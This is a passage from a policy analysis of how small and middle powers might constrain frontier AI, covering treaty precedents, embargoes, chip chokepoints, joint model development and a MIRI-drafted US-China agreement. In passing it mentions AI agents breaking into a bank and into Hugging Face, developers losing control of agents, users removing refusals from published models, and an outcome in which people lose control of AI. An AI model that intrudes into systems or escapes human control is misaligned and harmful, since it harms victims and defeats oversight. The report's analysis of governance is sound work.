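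Neither text dealt with what had happened in June. The Call's signatories warned against a wider gap in access to AI's benefits, and those in Paris wanted AI to be "widely available to all", but Washington could issue the same order again without breaking any promise. The incident channel with China is similarly limited for other countries. If an American AI agent broke into a bank in Nairobi, nothing Washington and Beijing have announced would require either to tell Kenya.

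## Whether the record of weapons treaties applies to advanced AI

Norway helped lead the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions long before it launched the Call for control of frontier AI, so its diplomats know how to build a coalition against a weapon. But the same method may not work on AI, which governments and companies badly want and which, unlike landmines, is used in hospitals and banks.

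Scholars who compare AI with older weapons often choose nuclear ones. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that make this comparison. Scholars repeatedly point out the same differences: AI is software, it advances faster, private companies build it, and nothing like Hiroshima has made governments agree on the danger. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

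*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares AI to nuclear weapons partly because AI researchers already share intuitions about deterrence, which is convenient but does not show that the comparison fits. The length of the nuclear record is a better reason. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, and only two major ones in the rest of arms control since 1945. However, smaller states led few of the nuclear agreements, so the comparison should also include landmine treaties, where they did lead.

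### What makes a ban hold

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) examines attempts to restrain weapons, from ancient bans on poison to the modern ban on cluster munitions. It counts an attempt as a success only if it changed what states did. In Scharre and Lamberth's account, governments weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, and military value matters most. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than poison gas, but most states gave up gas while the nuclear powers kept their warheads. A ban also has to be workable, which is easier if it is clear what is banned, states can see who violates the ban, and only a few states need to agree.

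The table applies these features to AI, and adds economic value and private ownership.

| Feature | Landmines | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military and economic value | Low for most armies, higher for a threatened frontier state; no civilian value | Very high for deterrence; civilian nuclear power is partly separable | High for both armies and businesses |
| Visible victims | Thousands every year | Survivors of two bombed cities and of tests | Few so far from the dangers the rules target |
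| Clear line | Yes, a mine that a person sets off | Yes, a nuclear explosive | Disputed |
| Ease of checking | No inspectors, but mines leave evidence | Inspectors can measure nuclear material | Software is easy to hide, large groups of chips less so |
| Producers | More than fifty states at one time | Nine states | A few companies at the frontier, many more behind it |
| Ownership | Armies and their suppliers | Governments | Private companies with customers worldwide |

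*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) rates AI's value as a bigger obstacle to restriction than that of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It argues that AI's military and economic uses are inseparable, so restricting one would mean restricting the other, and that leading in AI brings prestige, whereas using poison gas brings disgrace. These ratings are one author's judgement, and the claim that the uses are inseparable is too strong for narrow rules, since a bank, for example, would lose nothing if its AI model refused to help design a virus.

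How much the expected gains matter depends on whether each government would stop racing if it were sure that its rival had stopped. If governments would race ahead anyway, inspections could not help. If they would stop, the problem is mostly a lack of assurance, and trusted inspections might solve it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* leans towards the view that governments would race ahead, but acknowledges that other researchers think they would stop. The question is unsettled, and smaller states have far more to offer if those researchers are right.

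A clear line is hard to draw for AI because the term covers so much. Scharre and Lamberth compare a promise to use no military AI with a promise in the 1890s to use no industrial technology in war. States did restrict particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets, so narrower rules on AI are possible. One such rule could set a computing threshold, much as the cluster munitions treaty counts bomblets. But a fixed threshold would permit more capable systems every year, because developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computing, while ten bomblets do about as much damage now as they did in 2008.

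Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few suppliers. Baker argues that if governments concentrated on these chips and prepared early, they could make verifying an AI treaty about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons. Hatz reports two limits to this approach. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation. A trained model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can also leak and run elsewhere, a risk with no direct nuclear equivalent.

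### What smaller states have on their side

The small number of frontier developers helps, since a rule that a handful of companies follow would cover most of the newest models. These companies also need foreign customers in a way that bomb makers did not. Only governments bought Textron's cluster bombs, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell to businesses and individuals across Europe and Asia. Smaller states also have some of the necessary talent. Britain's testing institute, for example, examines models that no British-owned company could build.

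Their other advantage is that neither AI power has much reason to see them as a rival. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear work. One study in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. A plan from Norway or Singapore would not raise that suspicion, just as Ireland's did not in 1958. But even if the AI powers trusted the proposer, they could still refuse to admit inspectors, who might see trade secrets and military work.

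The advantage of having few producers is temporary for any given model. Anyone can download a published model, and other companies learn to match an unpublished one at lower cost. A coalition might therefore influence who has the most dangerous abilities this year but have very little say over who has them two years later.

Campaigning for limits on advanced AI is also harder because there are few identifiable victims, so campaigners have little evidence comparable to what the landmine campaign had about the injured. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, for example, the victim was a company. Scharre and Lamberth note that states did not fully grasp the horror of gas or nuclear weapons until someone used them. The early ban on blinding lasers is an exception, but armies gave up little because they may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily.

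### Twenty-nine months

The landmine treaty took effect quickly, in March 1999. That was 77 months after campaigners began asking for a ban in October 1992, and 29 months after Axworthy's invitation in October 1996. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in March 1970, 137 months after Aiken's first draft.

Mines changed little in that time, but AI would have advanced. Suppose a foreign minister had issued an invitation like Axworthy's in March 2025. At that point, a model could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled human about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that this task length is now up to 27 hours and is doubling about every 3.6 months.

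| Months since the invitation | Landmine treaty | Same schedule for AI | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Invitation, October 1996 | March 2025 | About 1 hour |
| 14 | Signing, December 1997 | May 2026 | About 10 hours (estimated from the figures on either side) |
| 20 | Awaiting ratifications, June 1998 | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |
| 29 | Entry into force, March 1999 | August 2027 | About 150 hours, if the pace continues |

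The last figure comes from two and a half more doublings in nine months and equals nearly four working weeks. METR used newer and harder tasks for the 27-hour figure, so the comparison with 2025 is rough. Even so, the negotiators would have started when models could handle an hour's work and finished the treaty when models could handle much longer tasks.

A treaty that specifies the wrong technology can leave large gaps. In 1899 governments banned shells filled with poison gas but not gas in canisters, and Germany used that loophole in the First World War. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that rules on new technology last longer when they address a weapon's purpose, as the laser ban does, rather than its technical details. An AI treaty could limit computing power, which inspectors can check, but any threshold would soon go out of date. A rule against models that can help make biological weapons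 would last longer, but testers would have to agree on how much help is too much.

The pace of AI development is a reason to agree on rules before a crisis and to write them so that governments can update them without a new treaty. It does not prove that agreement must come too late. Whether agreement comes in time depends on how long passes between convincing evidence of a danger and the release of the model that poses it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that this period is unusually short, but acknowledges that this is a conjecture.

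### Do treaties work at all?

The broadest evidence on treaties comes from a 2022 study by the lawyer Steven Hoffman and colleagues, summarised in Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. The team looked for every statistical study of the effects of treaties among more than two countries. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies, 82 of which gave enough detail to pool, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, Nautilus' interview with Poirier. The studies covered treaties on trade and finance, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security.

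Only the trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their intended effects. In the other five areas, the pooled studies showed no significant effect in the intended direction. Enforcement, meaning a possible penalty from a court, committee or other legal authority, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency did not. Treaties negotiated by smaller groups did better, and effects looked larger soon after signing than after ratification. Poirier suggests that the attention and contact during negotiations may matter more than the resulting law.

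These results are reason for caution about arms control treaties, but they do not settle whether such treaties work. The study left out treaties between two countries, and so most of the American and Soviet limits on nuclear missiles. It also pooled results using a statistic that reflects how certain each estimated effect was as well as how large. Security treaties are especially hard to test, because nobody can observe a world without the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the states that joined it may have been the ones that did not want the bomb anyway. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that statistical studies of that treaty disagree. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* still concludes that the treaty probably helped.

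The landmine treaty does not fit the average well either. Its members destroyed millions of mines even though it has no penalties. But penalties would have mattered most where the treaty failed, such as when Ukraine used mines while still a member.

If the finding on enforcement applies to AI, the EU's power to fine a developer or withdraw its model matters more than either of the autumn's declarations. The finding on small groups is less encouraging for smaller states, because the smallest group that could usefully limit frontier AI is the United States and China.

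### Testing, bans and limits

Rules on testing and incident reporting resemble the scientific work behind the nuclear test ban more than they do any weapons ban. They also have a precedent in nuclear power and aviation, where operators report accidents and near misses so that others can avoid them. One author in Hatz's review recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report, a detail the Paris signatories left for later. Smaller states can do most of this without asking the AI powers to give up any ability. But members of the Arms Trade Treaty often fail to report, and Hoffman's results suggest that reporting rules need to be backed by a penalty.

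Landmines and blinding lasers are the closest precedents for bans on particular uses of AI, and whether such a ban succeeds will probably depend on how valuable the use is. Autonomous weapons would be hard to ban because armies have a strong reason to want them. *The Tragedy of Productivity* cites an estimate that about nine in ten strikes by exploding drones in Ukraine fail because the signal is jammed or the target is out of range, and software that can finish the attack alone solves much of that problem. IFSH's *How (not) to stop the killer robots* describes the work of Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, who argue that autonomous weapons can't be banned as a category and that states should instead require human control over critical steps in targeting.

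A ban on AI help with biological weapons looks much more achievable. Hardly any paying customers want that help, so developers would lose little revenue by refusing it. The landmine comparison is too pessimistic here because the companies that would have to obey the ban are not the ones that want to do the harm. The ban would be weakest for published models, since users can remove the refusals.

Agreements to limit AI development resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the missile treaties between the superpowers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such an agreement, to be led by the United States and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers AI far smarter than people a threat to human survival. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴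 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of more than 16 top-end chips would have to be kept at a monitored site; 16 such chips cost about $500,000 in total in 2025.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that states accepted nuclear inspectors because they thought the risk of nuclear war was unacceptable. It predicts that governments willing to negotiate AI limits will view the risks of AI similarly, and cites a 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by leading American and Chinese AI figures. But signing that statement did not commit these scientists and executives to letting foreign inspectors into data centres. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats governments' willingness to accept such monitoring as an open question.

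Neither the United States nor China is likely to stop alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates twelve months for a rival that starts six months behind, because the rival makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. Either way, smaller states would have to persuade Washington and Beijing together, as Aiken had to persuade Washington and Moscow.

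Small and middle powers might have more to bargain with than it seems. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China alone stopped advancing AI, someone else would catch up, probably within a couple of years. Countries that already train large models, such as France and Canada, would then be in a similar position to the potential nuclear states that won Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The AI powers might likewise have to offer them something in return for accepting limits, perhaps access to their models or a seat on the body that sets them.

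## 2025 to 2026: Plans to give a coalition leverage over the AI powers

The governments that signed the autumn's declarations did not threaten to penalize the United States or China for ignoring them. Since late 2025, researchers and campaigners have worked out how a coalition might do so. Some want middle powers to embargo any country that tries to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Others want them to use their hold over chip supplies, or to pool their money and train their own frontier models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks the United States and China have to lead.

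### The case against relying on an ally

The easiest policy for most middle powers is to stay close to the United States and hope for good treatment. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this the "Vassal's Wager" and argues that it is a bad bet. It assumes that once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI will also improve fastest, so its lead can only grow. In its model, a race then ends in one of three ways: one country gains a decisive advantage over all the others, people lose control of the AI, or a country that is falling behind attacks the leader while it still can.

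An American ally would do well only if the United States won the AI race, kept control of its AI, avoided a war with China and chose to respect the ally's independence. If each of these has a 70 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent.

The premise of a growing lead is open to doubt because other developers have so far stayed within months of the leaders, partly by training on the answers of the leaders' models. The paper acknowledges that the outcome is much harder to predict if progress stalls before AI automates research. Refusing the wager helps a middle power only if it has a better option. If it broke with Washington and failed to stop the race, it would face the same dangers without US protection.

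### An embargo on superintelligence

The same team has drafted an agreement that middle powers could start without either AI power. Members would accept inspections like those in MIRI's draft treaty and put growing pressure on non-members to accept them too. Alex Amadori and two of the other authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

| Situation | What members would do |
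|---|---|
| A country stays outside the agreement | Stop selling it AI hardware and software, and restrict imports of its AI services |
| It does dangerous AI research outside the inspections | Tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions |
| It goes further | Impose a broad embargo, then cut it off from their economies completely |
| Its research is extremely dangerous | Treat the work as equivalent to an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence |

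Members would agree in advance on each red line and its penalty, and all of them would act at the same time. The target would then know what to expect and would find it harder to punish one member for the decision.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. The population condition is much harder for rich countries to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea together have nearly 30 per cent of world output but only about 9 per cent of its people. The EU and India alone would just meet both conditions, but India signed neither of the autumn's declarations.

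Under the plan, the coalition would grow because each new member would increase the trade that outsiders lose. Eventually one AI power might join to isolate the other, which would then have little choice but to join too. Timing matters a great deal because American or Chinese leaders might put up with almost any embargo if they came to believe that superintelligence was a few years away and would give them lasting dominance.

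Members would lose trade under the plan. The EU and the United States trade more than €1.6 trillion of goods and services a year. In 2025, the EU prepared tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, then suspended them and accepted a 15 per cent American tariff on most of its exports. Since the EU backed down in an ordinary trade dispute, it is unlikely to threaten complete economic isolation over a risk that many of its leaders doubt.

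The United States could also negotiate with members one at a time, offering one a tariff cut and threatening to withdraw American troops from another. The plan's proponents have conceded that their first version did not address this, and have suggested heavy penalties for members that defect. The German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* reports that Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, wrote in July 2026 that middle powers have no coherent basis for alignment. Colby has an interest in middle powers believing this, but few countries signed both of the autumn's texts, which supports his point.

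The last step, the use of force, is the least credible. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a treaty among willing states cannot make another country's research count as an armed attack. Most of the likely members are American allies that could not fight the United States. Britain and France have nuclear weapons, but a nuclear threat over a breach as hard to define as a dangerous training run would not convince anyone. The coalition would therefore have to rely on the embargo alone.

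### The firms that are hard to replace

A narrower form of pressure would use the chip industry, where a few smaller economies have positions that the AI powers cannot quickly fill.

| Supplier | Product | Position |
|---|---|---|
| ASML, Netherlands | Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits | The only maker |
| TSMC, Taiwan | Manufacture of the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's | About nine-tenths of world output, by common estimates |
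| SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea | High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors | About four-fifths of shipments in mid-2025 |
| Tokyo Electron, Japan | Machines that coat silicon wafers and develop the printed pattern | Nearly all of those used with EUV |
| JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu, Japan | Light-sensitive chemicals for printing circuits | Most of the world's supply |

A government would restrict one of these products by requiring a licence for every shipment and refusing licences for certain uses. It would usually need its neighbours' help. South Korean memory, for example, often goes to Taiwan, where TSMC joins it to Nvidia's processors. The finished chips then go to American data centres, so Seoul would have to stop Taiwan from sending them.

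These measures would also take effect at very different speeds. If ASML stopped selling new machines, chipmakers could keep using their existing ones for years. If it stopped supplying parts and repairs, output would fall much sooner, but most of the machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, so the Dutch would first hurt two countries they needed as partners. A memory embargo would work faster, because manufacturers need new memory for every leading AI processor they make.

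### Two years without Korean memory

According to Counterpoint Research, SK Hynix supplied 62 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second quarter of 2025, the American firm Micron 21 per cent and Samsung 17 per cent. Samsung has since regained some market share, and the two Korean firms still dominate the market.

Suppose American AI companies own 100 units of computing power and plan to double it every year, but South Korea stops all memory chip sales to them. Suppose also that chipmakers have three months' worth of memory in stock, and that Micron keeps supplying enough for 21 units a year but cannot expand.

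| | As planned | Under the embargo |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| Added in year 1 | 100 | 46 (25 from stock, 21 from Micron) |
| End of year 1 | 200 | 146 |
| Added in year 2 | 200 | 21 |
| End of year 2 | 400 | 167 |

After two years the companies would have about two-fifths of what they had planned, but still two-thirds more than when the embargo began. They could also move chips from serving customers to training new models, so the embargo would reduce their income before it slowed their research. It would not stop a training run already under way. In practice Micron would expand as fast as it could, but it makes much of its memory in Japan and Taiwan, so an embargo that included both would leave the companies with far less.

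Restricting exports can push the target to replace its supplier. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment of three chip-making chemicals to South Korea. Japan supplied more than 90 per cent of South Korea's imports of two of them. Korean factories never had to stop, because Japan still approved many shipments and the companies found other suppliers. Seoul spent heavily on domestic production, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. A full embargo would have hurt more, but also given South Korea a stronger reason to replace Japanese suppliers for good. The United States has already started to build domestic supply, with TSMC making advanced chips in Arizona. The anti-superintelligence plan itself predicts that the AI powers will build their own supply chains within a handful of years.

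### How Washington and Beijing could hit back

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) predicts that the United States would react even to a coalition that makes no threats. Washington could attach conditions to licences for advanced AI chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, put tariffs on semiconductors, or use its security relationships to discourage countries from joining. American rules already cover some chip equipment made abroad with American technology. ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, so if the Dutch withheld those machines, the United States could shut down their production. Taiwan relies on American arms to defend against a Chinese invasion, and South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops, so both seem very unlikely to start an embargo against the United States.

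Many of these countries have also joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on secure AI supply chains. Its 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, which says signing Pax Silica is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." The letter seems to be aimed at a Chinese-led AI organisation, but its wording would also cover a coalition of middle powers. The department may never have sent it.

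China would retaliate by restricting raw materials and basic parts. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant. Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks, and in November the Dutch government suspended the order it had used to take control. China had also announced new rare-earth controls in October that would have applied to some advanced chips made abroad, but it suspended them in November. A coalition that restricted only the United States would avoid this retaliation but would help China catch up.

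For these reasons Brookings advises middle powers not to use their suppliers to apply pressure, and to let mutual dependence encourage restraint. That seems right for an embargo, but quiet bargaining is more realistic for a smaller request. Chatham House recommends that countries pick one or two niches in the supply chain, protect them from foreign buyers and trade what they make for guaranteed long-term access to frontier models. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting left behind* suggests a similar trade for liberal democracies, in which they would help the United States against China in return for guarantees.

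The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) argues in *'Middle Power Leverage' is Vassalage with Better Branding* that tying European industry to American AI companies through deals like these would only make Europe more dependent. Her objection is strongest when a deal secures only access. If the Netherlands got only a promise of continued service, it would have used its best bargaining position on something that does not make the models any safer. It could also ask for prompt warning of serious incidents, which would be a very small burden on an American developer.

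### Pooling computers, power and people

The third plan would reduce the need for American models. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), Abecassis, Barry and 27 colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, propose that "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with some AI strength, train frontier models together. They argue that training costs the same however many people later use the model, so ten countries can share the cost. The cost of running the model grows with the number of users, and each country can pay its own users' share.

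They count 79,000 top-end chips, or the equivalent, in the G7 countries other than the United States in October 2025, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. They think shared use of existing and planned machines could produce frontier models within a few years. They also point out that 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, but that figure includes people who now work for American companies and would have to be persuaded to leave.

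Sites in different countries could share the training of a model. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey explain in *Access is Not Safety* that newer methods let each site train its own copy on different data for a while, after which the sites exchange and combine what the copies have learned. The sites need to communicate far less often than chips in a single data centre do. Sweden could then contribute low-carbon electricity while another country contributed chips. But nobody has shown that the newest of these methods work at the scale of the largest models. The methods also do not add chips, and Europe has about a tenth of America's working AI computing power.

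The table sets three estimates of the cost beside Brookings' figures for what Europe and five American companies plan to spend.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| One leading training run in 2028, projected by Abecassis and colleagues | $6.6 billion |
| The computers for it | $20.6 billion |
| EU plan for up to seven "gigafactories", public and private money | €30 billion, about $35 billion |
| Joint frontier effort over four years, Leicht's estimate | About $500 billion |
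| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in 2026 | More than $700 billion |

By the memo's projections, the EU's plan would pay for one leading cluster in 2028 and a few training runs. Anton Leicht arrives at a far larger sum in the podcast episode *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, because a developer also has to pay for research, staff and failed experiments, and then buy a bigger cluster the next year. The American total covers ordinary cloud services as well as AI, so a joint project would not need to match it.

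Leicht's $500 billion project would cost about $125 billion a year, a little over 5 per cent of the roughly €2 trillion (about $2.3 trillion) that EU public authorities spend annually on goods, services and works. Europe could afford it, but Brookings doubts that European governments would agree on who pays and where the data centres go, and notes that public money for the gigafactories has shrunk since 2025. The memo forecast large gigafactories by 2027, but the first should now open in about mid-2028.

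The hardest part is getting the chips. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings considers a promising start, plans to use about 27,500 processors from the American company Nvidia. A joint European project would probably have to buy from Nvidia too, and Washington could refuse the export licence. The coalition would be most vulnerable to a refusal in its first years, before it had its own model.

Leicht's *Import Imperatives* calls it exceedingly unlikely that middle powers will build frontier AI and recommends that they negotiate imports instead. Leicht's *The Moonshot* allows that determined states might have enough energy, talent and money, but notes that even xAI has ended up renting out computing power to Anthropic. *The Race Worth Winning*, by Leicht and Ball (2026), recommends that middle powers concentrate on using frontier AI well in government and business. Brookings also advises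 against copying general-purpose models. It favours AI for hospitals, railways and power grids, where buyers care who controls the system, and wants governments to commit part of their purchasing budgets in advance.

### Would another developer make AI safer?

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey make the best safety case for a joint project. A customer can test a finished model, but by then its developers have already shaped its behaviour by choosing what to reward in training. A partnership of democracies would make those choices itself. It might reward honesty more and work less hurriedly, since it would not have to compete with rivals for sales. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey add that none of this would make the partnership careful "by default".

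Governments have other reasons to hurry. Ministers who had spent $500 billion would want results before an election, and the project would exist because its members were afraid of falling behind. The American companies might speed up in response. Each additional frontier developer could also lose control of an agent, and any later agreement on limits would have to cover it.

Publishing the models would make this worse. In the same interview, reposted from 80,000 Hours, Leicht considers a coalition that stays four months behind the American companies and publishes its models. Any dangerous ability an American model acquired would reach terrorists and hostile states four months later, so defenders would have only that long to prepare. Leicht doubts that the US government would tolerate this.

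A joint developer would probably help safety only if it kept its most dangerous models private, let outsiders inspect its training and committed in advance to stop at agreed limits. Otherwise it would mostly add a competitor. If it met those conditions, it could offer to stop if the AI powers did, which a country with no frontier programme cannot do. A joint developer would also be incompatible with the anti-superintelligence coalition, because that plan borrows its inspections from MIRI, and they come with a limit on training far below what a frontier model needs.

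### Starting with Washington and Beijing

MIRI's draft agreement reverses the first plan by starting with the United States and China. Scher and colleagues argue that no deal can hold if it ignores American and Chinese interests, and that nearly every other country would follow those two. An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The two countries would be its only members at first, because a small council can change the rules quickly.

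The draft would limit the computing used to train a model to about a quarter of what was used for DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Because better algorithms could make a limit on computing less effective, the agreement would also ban some AI research. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect banned research, while intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden chips by tracking sales records and electricity use. MIRI's *Summary* adds that members could impose sanctions on a country that built superintelligence anyway and, as a last resort, carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on its facilities.

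Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed agreement the world would give up useful AI, American companies would lose their lead, inspections might leak secrets, and the controls could help authoritarian governments. They also say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, which is the proposal's weakest point.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues from history that rivals can unite against a common threat. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union fought Germany together despite their hostility to each other, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. But Germany and Japan had already invaded other countries by then, while the threat from superintelligence is still a forecast. The essay says only that it expects the danger to become clearer, hopefully in time. It also argues that deterrence would fail against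 leaders who think they can win the race, which is a serious objection to the middle powers' embargo.

Smaller states would have little formal say at first, as most countries did when the superpowers drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. MIRI argues that the agreement could work without every country if its members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. But inspectors could not track new chips without help from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The draft lets the Council admit states with particular leverage over AI development, so these four would have a good claim to a seat and could ask for one before agreeing to cooperate.

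### Which plan fits which future

Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, sort possible futures into four scenarios by how fast the best AI improves and how far it stays ahead of cheap alternatives. They call this lead the "frontier premium". The table uses their names for the scenarios and adds what each would probably mean for these plans.

| Scenario | Progress | Gap | What it would mean for the plans |
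|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Cheap models are good enough, so joint development would mostly duplicate them |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Joint development has time to catch up, and chip suppliers can bargain for access |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Dangerous abilities spread quickly, so limits would have to cover many developers |
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Chip suppliers matter most, and a joint project would probably fall further behind |

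In Chokepoint World, a few companies build systems that nobody else can copy, and the United States has the means and the incentive to restrict them. A deal between Washington and Beijing would be easiest to verify here, because only a few companies would need monitoring, but the leading country would have the least reason to accept one. An embargo would be most likely to work before either AI power pulled ahead, while neither was confident of winning.

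Winter-Levy and colleagues conclude that a position in the supply chain is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those where AI threatens middle powers most. Most countries have no company like ASML or SK Hynix and would have to contribute something else, such as electricity, money or a market. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) describes their choice as aligning with an AI power or coordinating with one another. A country can keep both options open for a time by buying American models while building shared testing and reserve computing capacity with its neighbours. It cannot do this indefinitely, because chip suppliers lose leverage as the AI powers build factories at home, and a joint project that starts later has further to catch up.
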